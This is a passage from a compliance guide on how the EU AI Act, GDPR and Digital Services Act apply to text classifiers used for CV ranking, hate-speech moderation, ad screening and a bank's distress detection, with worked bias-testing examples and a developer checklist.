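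The most workable exception for the CVs is explicit consent with a real alternative. A recruiter would read the CVs of applicants who refuse and give them the same chance. If 100 of 1,000 applicants refuse, this takes five hours at three minutes per CV. The employer can also ask applicants to leave out sensitive details, and use a program on its own computers to remove any that remain before sending the text to the model's supplier, though the program will miss some of these details.

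To test for bias, the firm should start by submitting invented CVs as ordinary documents, so that they pass through every stage. Suppose the first stage fails to recognise the degree in 12% of CVs with a foreign university and in 2% of the others, and the tool never shortlists anyone unless it recognises a degree. If it shortlists 30% of the people whose degrees it recognises, it selects 26.4% of those with a foreign university and 29.4% of the others. A test that began at the scoring stage would miss this gap.

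Invented CVs are less useful for testing how the tool treats real second-language writing. If that test requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, the firm needs group totals from several employers, because it has no applicants of its own.

Older ranking tools can serve as a benchmark for a language model. Punzi and colleagues explain that some compare CVs with job descriptions by weighted keyword overlap, which is easier to inspect but captures less of the meaning. If a keyword tool finds suitable people as well as the language model does, and with a smaller gap between groups, an employer will struggle to justify using the language model.

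From December 2027 the firm must have technical documentation, instructions that report accuracy for relevant groups, and a system that produces logs. Punzi and colleagues offer a checklist of questions for this work, based on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act. They developed it with software and compliance staff at a partner bank. They illustrate it with a simplified example but leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The employer separately needs a data protection impact assessment and a contract with the firm as its processor.

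### A hate-speech classifier for a discussion platform

A platform with two million users wants to find posts that break hate-speech laws or its own rules. Its classifier scores every post and sends those with high scores to moderators.

Content moderation is not in Annex III, so the classifier is not high-risk, but using its scores for another purpose could change that. The Commission's draft treats a system that optimises the targeting of political advertising as intended to influence elections, which is a listed use. The law enforcement category could also apply if the platform analysed messages for the police, but not if it only reported death threats to them.

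Many posts reveal their authors' politics or religion, and the classifier's labels can reveal more. The label "hostile to Muslims", stored next to a username, is close to a record of a political opinion. It would be better to attach the label to the post, name the rule the post breaks, and avoid scoring each user. Reports from other users can be sensitive too, because someone who often reports attacks on Jews may be Jewish. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted its final guidelines on how the GDPR interacts with the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to an EDPB consultation report (2026), they clarify that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless this is strictly necessary.

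The platform also must not use the labels to target advertisements, because Article 26(3) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data. The EDPB confirms that this ban applies even if the platform has both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9.

The Article 6 basis is fairly clear. Under the guidelines, a platform may rely on legitimate interests when it voluntarily looks for illegal content. Under the 2025 consultation draft, such searches should also have safeguards for accuracy and avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). Sending posts to a moderator fits the draft better than deleting them automatically. The law firm GVZH notes that, under the draft, platforms should also avoid processing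 personal data as far as possible, so the classifier should receive posts without usernames.

The Article 9 exception is much harder to find:

- Users who state their own religion in a public post may have manifestly made it public. This does not cover posts in closed groups or posts about other people.
- The exception for legal claims may cover a reported post over which the victim could sue, but not a search through everyone's posts.
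- The exception for substantial public interest needs a law with suitable safeguards. The DSA protects platforms that search voluntarily, but it does not require them to search and has no specific safeguards for sensitive data in such searches.

The proposed GDPR exception for AI would help the platform little, because it covers sensitive data that a developer tries to avoid, whereas a hate-speech classifier is meant to find text about religion and ethnic origin. The platform can argue, by analogy with search engines, that its duties depend on its responsibilities and capabilities. A regulator would probably be reluctant to stop a platform from looking for illegal abuse, but a specific legal basis would be much safer than relying on that.

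The classifier's mistakes matter because it processes so many posts. Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* reports that the EDPB's draft warned of this effect. Suppose users write 200,000 posts a day and 0.5% are hateful. A classifier that flags 90% of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones will flag 900 hateful posts and 1,990 harmless ones each day. More than two thirds of the posts it sends to moderators are harmless.

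Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in one dialect and 1% of other harmless posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the platform needs about 2,300 harmless posts from each group. It can sort the posts by dialect without asking who wrote them, so this test may not require data on anyone's ethnic origin.

Other tests may require sensitive data about users. The platform might suspect that the classifier flags Muslims more often than other users when they discuss their own religion. Since July 2026, Article 4a(2) of the EU AI Act has allowed the platform to ask a sample of users about their religion, if this is strictly necessary and the suspected bias is likely to harm a fundamental right, such as freedom of expression. The usual six conditions apply, and the platform may decide not to test.

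The platform would have less freedom in that choice if it reached 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designated it as a very large platform. The DSA would then require it to assess systemic risks, including discrimination by its moderation system. Without results by group, the platform would struggle to assess discrimination convincingly.

The platform needs no technical documentation under the AI Act's high-risk rules, though a short note on why the system is outside Annex III is sensible. Under the GDPR, it should keep an impact assessment and, if it relies on Article 4a, its reasons for using sensitive data. The DSA requires the platform to tell users why it removed their posts and whether it used automated means. Unless it is a small company, it must also publish indicators of its automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must break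 accuracy down by official EU language. These figures could show that a classifier performs worse in Maltese than in German, but not that it performs worse for people who write German as a second language.

### Advertisements on the same platform

Stricter duties apply if the platform also publishes small ads. In 2018 somebody posted an ad on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her request. By then it had appeared on other websites, where it remained accessible, according to the Maltese data protection authority, IDPC.

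The Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that a marketplace like Russmedia's is a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. According to the press release, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before they are published and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, the operator must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another Article 9 exception applies. The operative part, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23*, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which for a busy marketplace probably include a text classifier.

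Suppose the platform receives 5,000 advertisements a day and 1% contain sensitive data. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will miss two or three advertisements with sensitive data a day. It will select about 196 a day for an identity check, which is a manageable amount of work for a commercial marketplace.

The platform cannot avoid these checks by promising to delete advertisements after a complaint. The law firm Reed Smith reads the judgment to mean that the DSA's liability exemptions do not override GDPR obligations. The Court also rejected the argument that the checks amount to a general duty to monitor users, which EU law forbids.

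It is unsettled whether the same duty applies to ordinary posts. According to a Mondaq account of the judgment, Russmedia was a controller because it set the terms of the advertisements' presentation, reserved broad rights over their content and could use them for its own commercial purposes. Many social networks do the same with posts. But if 5% of the platform's 200,000 daily posts contained sensitive data, the same classifier would select about 15,200 for identity checks every day. People would have to prove who they are before discussing their own religion or illness. That would seriously restrict anonymous speech, which is a strong reason to confine the ruling to advertisements until the Court decides otherwise.

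The judgment helps justify the classifier that screens the advertisements. If the GDPR requires an operator to identify sensitive data, it can hardly prohibit the processing needed to identify them. This argument is weaker for the hate-speech classifier, because no comparable ruling requires the platform to scan its users' posts.

### A bank's classifier for illness and distress

A bank uses a classifier to find customer messages that suggest illness or distress, so that trained staff can offer a payment break or a phone call.

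This purpose is outside Annex III. Under the Commission's draft, the credit category does not cover systems that classify customers to give them tailored information, or systems that only monitor existing loans for early signs of financial distress. The bank must not use the results to assess anyone's creditworthiness. The classifier is not an emotion recognition system either, because it analyses typed words.

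A label such as "probably ill" is health data even when it is wrong. The bank should keep it separate from a label such as "expects to miss a payment", which does not necessarily concern health. If the bank combines the two in a single distress score, it will have difficulty using the financial information without also using the health data.

Explicit consent could cover the classifier if the message form asks customers whether the bank may use health information to offer them support, but some people in a crisis will ignore the question. The exception for vital interests applies only to people who are physically or legally unable to consent, so it might cover some emergencies but not an ordinary letter about chemotherapy. British law allows organisations, in some circumstances, to use health data to protect the economic well-being of people at risk. An EU country could adopt a similar law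 under the exception for substantial public interest. Without consent or such a law, it would be safer to design the classifier to look for payment problems and requests for help, and leave mentions of illness to the staff who read the messages.

The main harm here is a missed message. The bank can write 100 pairs of messages about the same problems, one in standard German and one in German typical of second-language writers. If the classifier finds 80 of the first kind and 60 of the second, it misses the second kind twice as often. To investigate further using data on real customers' ethnic origin, the bank can turn to Article 4a.

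The bank should keep a data protection impact assessment, its processing records and a note on why the system is not high-risk. The note should list every department and program that receives the score.

### When the bank uses the score for loans

A year later, the lending department notices that customers with high distress scores miss more payments, and adds the score to its loan model. The classifier has not changed, but it now helps evaluate creditworthiness, a use that Annex III lists. The classifier and the loan model now count as one high-risk system, which cannot be exempt because it profiles customers.

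The draft does not cover credit that isn't an essential service, such as premium credit cards and special loans for travel. A system meant only for those would remain outside the category, but it is high-risk if the bank also intends to use it for mortgages.

For most consumer loans of up to €100,000, the bank may not use health data in this way, even if it complies with the high-risk rules. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, excludes special-category data from creditworthiness assessments. The EU's mortgage directive does not expressly exclude this data, but the bank would still need new explicit consent under the GDPR, because customers who mentioned an illness to get a payment break did not consent to its use against them. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies if the score largely decides the loan.

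Article 25 of the AI Act determines who becomes the provider. The answer depends on how the bank obtained the software.

| Situation | Provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank built the classifier | The bank | It was already the provider and has given its system a high-risk purpose |
| A vendor sold the classifier for customer support only | The bank | It changed the intended purpose |
| The vendor also advertises the classifier for lending | The vendor | Lending was part of the intended purpose from the start |
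| The bank adds the score to a loan model from another vendor | Possibly the bank, for the loan model | The new input may be a substantial modification |

In the second situation, the original vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), but it remains the provider of the classifiers its other customers use for support. It must also help the bank comply, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

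The fourth situation is the hardest to judge. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new input that reveals illness could well affect compliance, because it creates a new risk of discrimination. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The bank should therefore ask the loan model's vendor before making the change.

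Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider must examine the combined system for bias and can no longer rely on tests of the classifier alone. Suppose the bank invents 400 mortgage applicants and runs each one through the system twice, changing only an earlier message to the bank. The system approves 280 when the message is about moving house and 208 when it is about chemotherapy. The bank would have to explain the 72 more refusals, which it could hardly do without referring to the illness.

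The bank would also need the full technical documentation, registration in the EU database, logs, an updated data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act lets banks keep the technical documentation with the records that financial services law requires. Blocking the lending department's software from reading the score would usually be simpler.

### When the classifier is a prompted general-purpose model

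Any of these developers could build a classifier by writing an instruction for a general-purpose language model. The instructions "Does this customer need help?" and "Will this customer repay a loan?" differ by only a few words, but the second describes a high-risk use. A company should therefore control who can edit the instruction and keep every version, as it would with program code.

It is also less clear who the provider is. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25 because the user decides its specific use. But under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system that its supplier markets for every purpose is already high-risk. Changing a system's purpose makes someone a provider under Article 25 only if the system was not high-risk before. An employer that used a chatbot marketed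 this way to rank CVs might therefore be only a deployer, while the supplier would have the provider's duties.

Suppliers can avoid this result by clearly excluding high-risk uses. An employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider, without a right to the supplier's help. A vendor that builds a CV tool on the model is better placed, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement and makes no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. A supplier can still refuse to sell the model for recruitment, and someone who downloads an open model may find nobody willing to sign an agreement.

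A developer that cannot inspect the training data doesn't know whether the model learned from biased hiring decisions or from forums full of abuse. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary does not show how the texts portrayed each group. Punzi and colleagues note that even open models can be hard to understand. A developer can keep sensitive texts in-house by running an open model on its own computers, but this does not explain the model's decisions.

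The developer must therefore rely more on testing outputs. It can compare several models on the same texts and choose one that is accurate and has a small gap between groups. It should stay on one version of the model where the supplier allows this, and test again after every update. If it cannot get enough information to meet the high-risk requirements, it needs another model or a simpler classifier.

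Language models can also give the same text different scores on different runs. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 4. She will fail in about 40% of runs. The developer should score a sample of texts several times, because random variation can look like a reaction to a changed name. For results near the pass mark, the developer could average several runs or ask a person to decide.

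### A checklist for developers

1. Write down what the classifier is for, who receives its output and which decisions the output can influence.
2. Check the prohibited practices, then Annex III. Assess connected programs together, and look for profiling before relying on an exemption.
3. Establish who is the provider under the AI Act and who is the controller under the GDPR. Agree with the model's supplier on information and access before building the product.
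4. Look for sensitive data in the texts, the examples in the instruction, the stored vectors and the labels. Remove what the classifier does not need.
5. Name an Article 6 basis and, for sensitive data, an Article 9 exception for everyday use. If no exception fits, change the design. Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of bias.
6. Choose the fairness measures and thresholds, then test the whole system with invented texts. Use people's sensitive data only if those tests and other data are not enough, and plan their deletion first.
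7. Decide which results a person will review, and give that person the time and authority to disagree.
8. Keep the instruction, the model version, the group totals and the reasons for each legal choice, along with any documents that the GDPR, the AI Act or the DSA requires.
9. Repeat these steps when the model, the instruction, the people it assesses or the use of its output changes.
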